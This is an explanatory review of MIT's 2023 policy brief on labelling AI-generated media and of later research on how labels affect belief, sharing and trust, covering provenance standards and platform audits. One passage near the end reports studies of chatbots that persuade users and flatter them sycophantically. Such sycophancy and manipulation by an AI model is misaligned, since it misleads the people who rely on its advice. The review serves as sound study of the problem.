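# The 2023 MIT policy brief on labelling AI-generated content

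## What is the MIT brief, and what does it say a label is for?

Generative AI is software that produces images, video, audio or text on request. By 2023 its output was realistic enough that people often struggled to tell it from the real thing. A popular proposal was to label it with a visible notice on or beside the content, so that viewers would know a machine had made it. In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief MIT published on 28 November 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues asked what such a label is supposed to achieve. The brief runs to eight pages before the references, and its main claim is that anyone who wants to label AI content must first choose an aim, because the two obvious aims call for labels on different things.

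All four authors worked at MIT at the time. Chloe Wittenberg was a postdoctoral associate in political science, Ziv Epstein a research assistant at the Media Lab, Adam Berinsky a professor of political science, and David Rand a professor of management science and of brain and cognitive sciences. They wrote the brief for *AI Policy Briefs*, a series that the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing produces with the MIT Washington Office to "help shape a technically informed discussion" of how to govern AI. One brief in the series proposes an overall framework for the United States, and each of the others covers a single topic. Brown's *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI* introduced four of the briefs together: the framework and those on labelling, large language models, and AI at work.

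Politicians and companies were already working on labels. In July 2023 seven leading technology companies had pledged at the White House to develop "robust technical mechanisms" for letting users know when content is AI-generated. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, would require developers of generative AI systems to include "clear and conspicuous" disclosures. In late October President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered labelling. According to Eastwood in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, this was partly to help Americans tell whether messages that appear to come from the government really do. Instagram, Google and TikTok were exploring their own labels. Wittenberg and colleagues thought it was still unclear what wording such labels should use, and that the answer depended on the labeller's goal.

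### Labels, watermarks and provenance data

Wittenberg and colleagues note that the popular press uses the word "watermark" loosely, even for notices that anybody can see. A label is text or a graphic, on or next to the content, that tells people about it. In the narrower sense, a watermark is a signal that the company behind an image generator hides in each image for software to detect. It is often too faint for the eye to see. Provenance data is a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since, with a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. One open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation similarly distinguish disclosure that humans see from disclosure that machines read.

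A platform can use a machine-readable label to produce a visible one. Its software finds a watermark, and the platform then shows the user an "AI-generated" notice. Nobody in this process checks whether the content is true. Germani (2026) points out in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that an invisible watermark encodes only which model the content came from. A visible label based on it therefore carries no information about truthfulness. Provenance data has the same limit. A signed record may establish that a photograph came straight from a camera, but somebody can still post it with a false caption.

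### Two aims, four kinds of content

One reason to label content is to tell viewers how it was made, which Wittenberg and colleagues call the "process-based" goal. A label that serves this goal, or process label, doesn't indicate whether the content is true or harmful. It belongs on anything made or edited with generative AI, whatever the format or subject.

The other reason is to keep content from misleading people. Here the label is a warning, a harm label, and it belongs on content that is likely to deceive, whatever tool produced it. The term in the brief for this goal is "impact-based"; Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, later switched to "harm-based". A platform could pursue both goals at once, but it would be doing two jobs. To show why, the authors sorted examples into a two-by-two table, given here in slightly shortened form:

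| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A video, built from scratch by an algorithm, of events that never happened; an image in which an algorithm has swapped one person's face for another's | Real footage that someone spliced to present it out of context; an image with a false title or caption |
| **Not misleading** | Digital art from a text prompt; a family photo from which an algorithm has removed strangers in the background | Digital art that someone drew on a touchscreen; a photo with its brightness and contrast adjusted |

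Process labels go on everything in the left-hand column, and harm labels on everything in the top row. The fabricated video gets both and the brightened photo gets neither, so the labeller's aim matters mainly for the rest. A process label would go on a piece of AI art that deceives nobody, but not on the spliced clip, which may deceive many people. Wittenberg and colleagues stress that such "cheapfakes", which take only ordinary editing or a wrong caption, may do as much damage as entirely synthetic media.

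A government that mandates process labels to fight deception will label many harmless pictures and miss many deceptive ones. The authors observe that calls to label AI content typically stem from worries about misinformation, yet, as they added in 2025, the resulting proposals often apply to all AI-generated media, whether or not it could mislead. Rand asked Eastwood whether the concern is really about AI-generated content or about misleading content.

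The table's rows are harder to apply than its columns, a difficulty the brief does not discuss at length. A photo's column depends on its history, but its row depends on what somebody is using it to claim. Removing strangers from a family photo is harmless, but the same edit to a news photograph of a crowd is not. The miscaptioned image would move to the bottom row if it had an accurate caption, even though the image itself would be unchanged. A process label can therefore, in principle, stay with a file permanently, whereas somebody has to judge the potential for harm again each time the file appears in a new post.

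The aim of reducing harm is also narrower than it sounds, because labels can only help with harm that comes from people believing something false. Besides election deepfakes and voice-cloning scams, the brief lists nonconsensual sexual imagery among the dangers. Telling viewers that such an image is fake does not undo the injury to the person in it.

In a footnote, Wittenberg and colleagues give three reasons why someone worried about misinformation might still choose process labels. Openness about where content comes from may be valuable in itself. Platforms may also find it easier and less contentious to estimate how content was made than to judge whether it is true. And because American attitudes to fact-checkers are highly polarised, people may accept a neutral label about method more readily than one that looks like a fact-checker's verdict.

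The argument from openness seems sound, but it does little for someone concerned about deception. The practical argument depends on platforms being able to detect AI content reliably, which the brief later questions. The argument from polarisation was a guess about psychology, and it has since lost some force. By 2025, Wittenberg and colleagues were citing research in which fact-checkers' labels worked even on people inclined to dismiss them as biased. Process labels might still meet less resistance, but avoiding verdicts now seems less necessary.

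A label's tone should depend on its aim. A process label should be neutral because much AI-generated content is innocent, while a harm label can sound negative because it is meant to make people believe and share the content less. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that a process label should probably not affect how a platform's algorithm ranks a post, since the post may be harmless or even beneficial. If the label marks AI content as false or misleading, the platform should "perhaps" also push the post down the feed, as platforms already do with other misinformation. The choice of regulator may also depend on the aim, since a system that flags all AI content could need different agencies from a rule about AI in political advertising.

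A label's aim also determines what counts as success. If a label is meant to slow the spread of a fake but leaves people as willing to share the post as before, it has failed. The same result is not a failure if the label is meant to inform people about how someone made the post, and the authors suggested in 2025 that it may even be desirable.

### Which words fit which aim

The two aims need different terms, and the brief's authors had survey data on this. Earlier in 2023, Epstein and Rand, with Cathy Fang and Antonio Arechar, had reported the survey in a working paper, *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* According to Eastwood, more than 5,100 people took part, in four languages, in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of nine terms: "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated",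 "artificial", "synthetic", "deepfake", "manipulated", "not real" or "edited". Participants then read descriptions of twenty types of content and judged whether their term applied to each.

Like the table in the brief, the twenty types of content varied in how they were made and whether they could mislead, which let the researchers see which of the two each term followed. Each person judged only one term, so seeing two terms side by side could not lead participants to invent a difference between them. If the groups were about equal, about 570 people judged each term, or a little over a hundred per country.

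Participants associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not it was made with AI. The result for "deepfake" is a little surprising, since "deep" comes from deep learning, a branch of AI. Participants seem to have understood the word mainly as meaning a fake. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" matched neither property closely, even though specialists like the term "synthetic".

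Adding "AI" to the label "manipulated" changed which content people thought it covered. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because, once a label mentions AI, people focus on whether an algorithm was involved and stop paying attention to anything else about the content. On this evidence, a platform that uses "AI manipulated" to warn people about deception would mostly be telling them how the content was made.

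Answers were similar across age, gender, education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI, but varied more by language. Participants in China took "artificial" to mean made by a human rather than occurring naturally, while in English, Portuguese and Spanish the word suggests automation. This difference arose only when "artificial" appeared without "intelligence". Rand concluded that nobody should take a label that works in the United States and apply it blindly elsewhere.

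Participants judged written descriptions, not actual pictures in a feed, so the survey is good evidence about what the words mean to people and much weaker evidence about what people do when they see them on a label. Participants also said that both process and harm labels would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. People can apparently understand "AI generated" as a statement about method and still draw a conclusion about truth from it. That hardly matters for a fantasy landscape, but it does for an AI-made image of something real. Wittenberg and colleagues accept that labelling all AI content, misleading or not, will probably reduce belief in some accurate content.

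### Scope, evidence and later versions

The brief covers images, graphics, audio and video, but not AI-written text, across many settings, including social media, news sites and search engines. This limit is slightly at odds with its evidence. To support the point that process labels lower belief in true content, the brief cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Longoni and colleagues, both of which tested written news headlines.

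*Labeling AI-Generated Content* acknowledges in its abstract that there was "little direct evidence" on whether labels on AI-generated media work, so it argues by analogy. A large body of research had found that warning labels reduce belief in, and sharing of, posts that fact-checkers have debunked, so labels on AI media might also help. The analogy fits harm labels better than process labels, because a fact-checker's label means somebody has examined the claim and found it false, which a process label doesn't require. It was an open question in 2023 whether viewers would react to process labels in the same way, and whether that would be desirable.

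The team ran two experiments with misleading AI-generated images, the first in October 2023, the month before the brief came out, and the second in December. In total, 7,579 Americans took part. The brief includes no results from either experiment.

A later version does seem to draw on them. It has the same title and belongs to *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI*, a collection that began with a call for papers from MIT's president and provost. MIT Libraries' *News from MIT Press* (2024) announced its open publication for that spring. Citations of this version differ on its authors. At least one adds Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski, while the reference in the 2025 article, which Péloquin-Skulski co-wrote, lists only the original four. In *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*, Brown describes the collection as 25 works in progress without formal peer review, and summarises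 the labelling paper in terms of the same two goals. Brown also credits the paper with finding that, under certain conditions, labels can make people less likely to believe or engage with misleading AI-generated images. The 2023 text does not include this finding.

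## Do AI labels change what people believe and share?

The brief's evidence that process labels lower belief came from two projects that tested labels on written news headlines. Researchers have since tested labels on images, policy arguments and videos, with mixed results.

### Written headlines

Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, showed Americans real headlines about COVID-19, each with a photo and tagged as written by either a human reporter or an AI reporter. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated half of the headlines true and half false. In the first experiment, 3,029 people each saw only one kind of tag. In the second, 1,005 people saw both. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4, but the researchers did not ask whether they would share it.

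The AI tag lowered perceived accuracy in both experiments. The paper gives the drops as "7.6pp" and "14.5pp", but its regression tables show drops of 0.076 and 0.145 points on the four-point scale. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) restates these as 1.9 and 3.63 percentage points, which matches dividing by four. Dividing by three, the scale's range, would give about 2.5 and 4.8. The effect is small on any of these measures, but it was consistent. In the first experiment, 41 of the 42 headlines seemed less accurate with the AI tag. The tag lowered perceived accuracy about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so it made people slightly more doubtful but no better at telling true from false.

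Longoni and colleagues compared an AI tag with a human tag, but a platform would normally leave human work unlabelled. Altay and Gilardi's first study made the more realistic comparison between an AI label and no label, with 1,976 Americans in the late summer of 2023, shortly before the brief came out. They took 16 news stories, half true and half false, and had ChatGPT write an alternative headline for each. Every participant saw eight human-written and eight AI-written headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy and the other half rated how likely they would be to share each post, both on six-point scales.

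The researchers divided participants into five groups. One saw no labels. A second saw an AI label on every AI-written headline, and a third on only half of them. A fourth saw AI labels on half of the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half of the human-written ones. The last group saw no AI labels, but saw every false headline marked as false.

Labelling all the AI-written headlines lowered their pooled accuracy and sharing ratings by 0.17 points. Perceived accuracy alone fell by 0.21 points. Sharing intentions fell by 0.12, but this was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.34 to a rise of 0.10. Mistakenly labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group, with similar drops in accuracy and sharing. The penalty therefore came from the label rather than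 the text. In the group without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

Labelling headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, over three times the effect of the AI label. It reduced sharing intentions (by 0.52 points) almost as much as perceived accuracy (by 0.58). Altay and Gilardi suggest that the AI label's effect on sharing might be weak because people are generally reluctant to share news, which leaves their answers little room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the "false" label lowered sharing intentions by half a point in the same study.

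### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second study to find out why an AI label lowers belief in a headline. It included about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three groups read different definitions of "AI-generated" before seeing labelled headlines, a fourth saw the labels without a definition, and a control group saw no labels.

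| Definition | What the researchers told participants | Change in ratings compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about what the label meant | −0.10 points |
| Weak | A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article; AI improved the clarity and style | No significant change |
| Medium | A journalist chose the topic; AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant change |
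| Strong | AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |

People given no definition of "AI-generated" lowered their ratings of the headlines about as much as people given the strong definition, in which AI did everything, and significantly more than people given the weak or medium definition. Readers apparently take an unexplained "AI-generated" label to mean that no human was involved in the writing. When asked directly what the label meant, they agreed most strongly, among the meanings offered, that AI had written the whole article. The study can't show whether people were put off by AI choosing the topic or by AI writing the article, since the strong definition included both.

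This also helps interpret the earlier experiments, in which Longoni and colleagues told participants that AI reporters worked with "limited to no human intervention". People seem to assume roughly this anyway, so the wording probably did not make their reactions unusually negative.

A newsroom that uses AI only to tidy its prose will lose some credibility if it adds an AI label without an explanation. An explanation might prevent that, but I would not expect it to work as well on a real platform.

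The participants in this study had to answer a question about the definition and then read it again, which social media users don't have to do.

### Misleading AI images

Findings about headlines may not carry over to images, because people treat a realistic picture as evidence that something happened. A headline may be true even if AI wrote it, but if AI made the only "photo" of an explosion, people lose their main reason to believe the explosion happened.

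Wittenberg and colleagues, who wrote the brief, ran two experiments in late 2023 using images that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Each participant saw one social media post with one of the images and said how likely they would be to share it, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

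In the first experiment, 3,223 people each saw one of 14 posts, either unlabelled or labelled "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" or "false". The second experiment, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, separated the two aims of labelling more clearly. Some labels described how the image was made, using the words "generated using artificial intelligence" or the vaguer "edited or digitally altered". Others warned that the image "could mislead people", and some did both.

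Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. Wittenberg and colleagues report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread, which allows comparisons between different scales. The average reduction was 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD, compared with 0.27 SD for "manipulated" and 0.23 SD for "false". Only the difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant.

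The plain AI label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Its effects on intentions to like, comment and look for more information were similarly small. The label may still deter sharing modestly, since the confidence intervals include drops of up to 0.15 and 0.18 SD. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI measurably reduced intentions to share, like and look for more information. In the second, the effects on intended engagement were weaker for all the labels, and many were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

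A label can make people believe a post less without making them less willing to share it. Forgetting the label can't be the reason, because the engagement questions came first. A likelier reason is that people share things for many purposes besides passing on facts. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, participants who saw no labels rated true headlines far more accurate than false ones, yet were slightly more willing to share the false ones. A striking AI image can still be funny, or useful for making a political point.

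A label combining the two messages, that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people, lowered belief by 0.34 SD. This was about 0.10 SD less than the sum of the messages' separate effects, a shortfall that could be due to chance. For the credibility of the image itself, the shortfall was 0.19 SD and statistically significant. One message seems to add less once the other has made people suspicious.

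"AI-generated" did well as a process label. Participants found it much more helpful than "false" or "misleading" for understanding how the content was made. The label is less suited to stopping a fake from spreading.

Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured what Americans said they would do after seeing one post, not what people do in a busy feed. The label was a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first. Many people were unfamiliar with generative AI in 2023. Since every image was misleading, the experiments can't show how labels affect accurate or harmless images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on platform labelling under EU law, cites later research in which AI labels also reduced belief in true claims.

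Berinsky, Rand and Wittenberg also declare ties to companies that label AI content. Google had funded research by Berinsky and Rand, Meta had funded research by Rand, and Wittenberg took a job at Meta after the experiments. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data, which limits how far such ties could have shaped the results.

A German experiment has since found a similar effect on belief. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users a mix of real and AI-made pictures and asked whether the events had taken place. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of the AI images by 0.27 SD, and a "misleading" label lowered them by 0.28 SD. These results don't clearly show that process and harm labels affect belief equally, because the text under the "misleading" heading also told people that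 AI had generated the image.

*It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which labels on political images led people to think humans had played less part in making them, whether or not AI had been involved. The labels did not change how true people thought the images were, or whether they intended to engage with them. The engagement result matches what the MIT team found for its plain AI label, but the belief result does not.

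### Policy arguments

The clearest null result comes from a study of AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

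The arguments raised support by almost ten points on average. The increase was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so participants had not simply ignored it. People above the median age were somewhat less persuaded by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label, but not significantly less than by unlabelled ones.

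Part of the conflict with the headline studies comes from differences in what each study measured, since people can evidently trust an article a little less without changing their minds about its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults from a random sample of the population. Adding a notice that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The notice also slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it.

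That also does not explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no drop in perceived accuracy. Chance may explain part of the difference between their result and the others. Their data are compatible with a fall of up to 2.7 points out of 100 compared with no label. The fall in Altay and Gilardi's second study was equivalent to about 2.4 points, so both results could be right. The falls in Altay and Gilardi's first study and in the British study were equivalent to about four points, which is harder to reconcile with Gallegos and colleagues' data.

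The wording of the label probably matters too. "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is flattering, and no platform uses a label like it. The messages also contained statistics and quotations from named experts, so readers could judge them by more than who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such arguments may be credible whoever makes them. A headline gives readers much less to judge, and an AI image loses its value as evidence once people learn where it came from. These differences in content seem to best explain the overall pattern, although no single experiment has compared all three kinds.

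A label can also fail because it tells people something they already suspect. In the policy study, 31 per cent of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message. In the chatbot experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 per cent of people who saw no AI label knew they were talking to a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. But warnings about a chatbot's behaviour don't always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people trusted a flattering chatbot less after being warned about its flattery, but the warning had little effect on whether they followed its advice. A basic notice that it was an AI did not change people's opinion of it.

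### Engagement on real platforms

Most of these studies asked people what they would do. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) examined what people did on TikTok before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. It found that disclosure reduced engagement, both on TikTok and in the paper's online experiments.

The TikTok data are the best available evidence on real behaviour, and they suggest that AI labels can reduce engagement. However, they do not come from a randomised experiment. Creators may have changed what they posted when the rule came in, and TikTok's algorithm may have treated labelled posts differently. The result is also weak evidence about misinformation, because viewers who scroll past a labelled dance video may be less impressed by it whether or not they believe it.

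Other studies have found that labels can lower or raise engagement. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that engagement fell when researchers labelled identical content as AI-generated, with the largest drop for emotional content. Engagement fell less when the label said that AI had only enhanced the content, which fits the finding that readers of headlines care how much of the work AI did. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement even though it made viewers think less of the videos' quality.

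A randomised trial on a live platform could settle more of this. A researcher at Hunan University registered one for early 2026, titled *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*. It would randomly assign tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" to posts on a large knowledge-sharing site and record what users click and like.

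## What trade-offs did the brief identify, and have they appeared?

A platform that wants to label AI content has to find it first. It can ask people to declare what they post, run software that looks for traces of AI, or read a signed record of where the file came from. Wittenberg and colleagues had the most hope for signed records, because they saw serious weaknesses in the alternatives. They also worried that labels might change how people judge unlabelled posts and how far they trust media in general.

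### Self-disclosure and detection

Asking creators to disclose AI-generated content requires very little of a platform, and many of the labelling programmes of 2023 relied on it. Most platforms still did two years later. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all required users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. Self-disclosure has some use for process labels, since honest creators may comply, but it does little against deception because people who post fakes to deceive are the least likely to admit it.

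Detection software looks for statistical patterns that AI generators leave in their output, so a platform could run it on every upload without creators' cooperation. The software produces a probability, and the platform has to decide how high that must be before it applies a label. A low threshold will put AI labels on real photographs, and a high one will miss fakes. Even a detector that wrongly flags one real photo in a hundred would mislabel 10,000 of every million real photos. Wittenberg and colleagues feared that such mistakes would make people lose confidence in the labels.

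Detectors also struggle with new generators and with images altered to evade them. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw no clear evidence that social media platforms were using detectors.

### How a signed record works

The provenance coalition C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. Suppose someone makes a picture with an image generator that supports them. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the software does roughly the following:

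1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, for example that AI generated it. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It adds a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the file.
3. It lists all of this in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a "manifest", which usually travels inside the image file.

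If someone later crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

To check the picture, a platform's software finds the latest manifest and tests the signature on its claim. It checks the signing time and whether the signer's certificate has since been revoked. Then, as C2PA's specification requires, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If anyone has changed the picture or the assertions, the hashes will not match.

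The software must also identify the signer, so C2PA (2025) relies on the same type of certificate as secure websites and signed PDFs. A certificate authority vouches for the signer, and the software trusts the signature if it trusts the authority.

A successful check shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the signer told the truth. Someone who extracted a camera's signing key could sign a fake as a genuine photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), a Microsoft technical report, therefore discusses protecting devices with secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a chip.

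### Do signed records solve the problem?

Wittenberg and colleagues argued that signed records are "less prone to manipulation and evasion" because software can create them at the same time as the content. They thought this could overcome both creators' dishonesty and detectors' errors.

That is right about forgery, because nobody can change "made with AI" to "taken with a camera" in a signed record without breaking the signature. But a deceiver can remove the record instead. A screenshot produces a new file without it, and some platforms strip it from files that users upload. The Washington Post tested platforms with an AI-made video in 2025. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and viewers had to click to find the notice in the description.

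Larger tests have had similar results. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved.

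Some of these failures come from companies using different signals. Meta helps steer C2PA, but its image generator did not seem to add Content Credentials. It used another metadata field, defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In other cases, a platform may have the information but not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the data only for internal purposes.

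These audits were also an easy test, since Indicator used well-known generators and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Someone who is trying to deceive people can choose a generator that doesn't attach signed records. Viewers can infer very little from a missing record, because most ordinary photographs don't have one either. In practice, signed records depend on cooperation almost as much as self-disclosure does, and they require it from the toolmaker, the person posting and the platform.

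The brief anticipated part of this, saying that signed records would need common standards and wide adoption, and that governments could mandate them. A mandate could make large companies add and display the data, which would close much of the gap that Indicator measured. It would help less with screenshots or generators whose makers ignore the law. A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but only if the generator adds one. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) summarises the Microsoft report as warning that no single technology can reliably separate AI content from authentic media, and that relying on any one of them could mislead the public.

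### What people infer from a missing label

If platforms miss a third or more of AI content even in easy tests, it matters how people interpret unlabelled posts. The concern raised in the brief about this came from research on fact-checking that Rand, one of its authors, had helped conduct.

In 2017, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half true and half false (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020). The control group saw no warnings. In the other group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. Overall, the rise for unmarked headlines was about a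 third as large as the fall for marked ones.

Trusting unmarked headlines more can be rational. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, expects half to be true, and believes that fact-checkers look at half of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they find. Then 25 false headlines get a warning, leaving 50 true and 25 false ones unmarked. An unmarked headline now has a 67 per cent chance of being true, up from 50. The reader's only mistake is to overestimate how many headlines the fact-checkers have looked at. When Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants, 21.5 per cent said they thought the unmarked headlines had been verified.

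A later experiment used a much more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, on 12 of 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants had all said they would share political content. Those who saw no stamps considered sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Those who saw "FALSE" stamps considered sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones, or about 21 per cent of all 16, so the stamps still reduced the overall figure. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. In that group the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly, presumably because people could now tell that unmarked headlines had not been checked.

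Wittenberg and colleagues conjectured that AI labels might have an "implied authenticity effect", leading people to assume that unlabelled content is real. In an early test, Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with headlines and found no statistically significant effect on the unlabelled ones in either.

The 2024 result is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it looks. Unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on the six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. On a 0-to-1 scale, the top of that interval is about 0.022, twice the effect Pennycook and colleagues found in 2017. The researchers had also told everyone, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label. The control group saw no labels, so its members may have assumed that people had written all the headlines. That would have hidden an implied authenticity effect, because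 the control group would have had it too.

Tests with images have mostly found the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, participants saw twelve posts, including six with AI images, three of which carried labels. Exposure to labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 SD), about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect.

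It is less clear whether belief in the fakes rose. For real photographs the increase was 0.024 and statistically significant, but for unlabelled AI images it was 0.011 and could easily have been chance. The difference between the two increases was not significant either. If the effect is mainly on real photographs, it is arguably good, because people are right to believe those more.

A small example shows why the share of AI posts that a platform labels matters so much. Imagine a feed of 100 posts, 40 with AI images and 60 with real ones, in which the platform labels ten of the AI images. Using the German estimates for the "AI-generated" label and for unlabelled images as a whole, perceived authenticity would change as follows:

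| Posts | Number | Change per post | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image, labelled | 10 | −0.091 | −0.91 |
| AI image, unlabelled | 30 | +0.019 | +0.57 |
| Real image, unlabelled | 60 | +0.019 | +1.14 |

The thirty missed AI images offset more than half the effect of the ten labels. Labelling fewer than about 17 per cent of AI images would make AI images as a whole seem more authentic than labelling none. In Indicator's audit, Instagram labelled 14 per cent, which is below that threshold. The calculation is rough, because the threshold falls to about 11 per cent with the lower estimate for AI images alone, and people who rarely see a label may not infer much from its absence.

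*It Works When It Works* found that labels on earlier images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later, unlabelled AI images. It suggests that the labels implied the unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out. Which effect is stronger may depend on the images and on how many labels people see, so the mixed results don't necessarily contradict one another.

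The most worrying result is that labelling AI images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this when they asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. The labels did reduce belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But participants seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, when at most it suggested that the picture was real. The same mistake would make a miscaptioned photograph, one of the brief's examples of misleading content, more believable even if the platform labelled every AI image.

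The "TRUE" stamps suggest a possible remedy, which is to label content made without AI. Wittenberg and colleagues thought an implied authenticity effect was especially likely without a system for validating such content, and Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "human-made" label. Content Credentials could support this label, because cameras can sign photographs just as generators can sign AI images. The label might stop people from assuming that every unlabelled image is real. But it could also put an official-looking mark on a miscaptioned photograph, so it would have to make very clear that it applies only to the picture.

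### Do labels make people distrust everything?

Wittenberg and colleagues also worried that so much attention to AI fakes could lead people to doubt real material. They cited evidence that general warnings, such as lessons about deepfakes, can make people sceptical of all media. Later studies suggest that the difference between a general warning and a label on a particular post matters.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a general warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023, the month the brief came out. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four AI-made fakes and judged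 whether each event had happened.

The video about disinformation raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16 per cent. For someone equally likely to answer either way, that would be a rise from 50 to about 54 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to fakes, and people did not get better at telling fakes from genuine news. The evidence is not especially strong, because a separate measure of participants' bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. The art video had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

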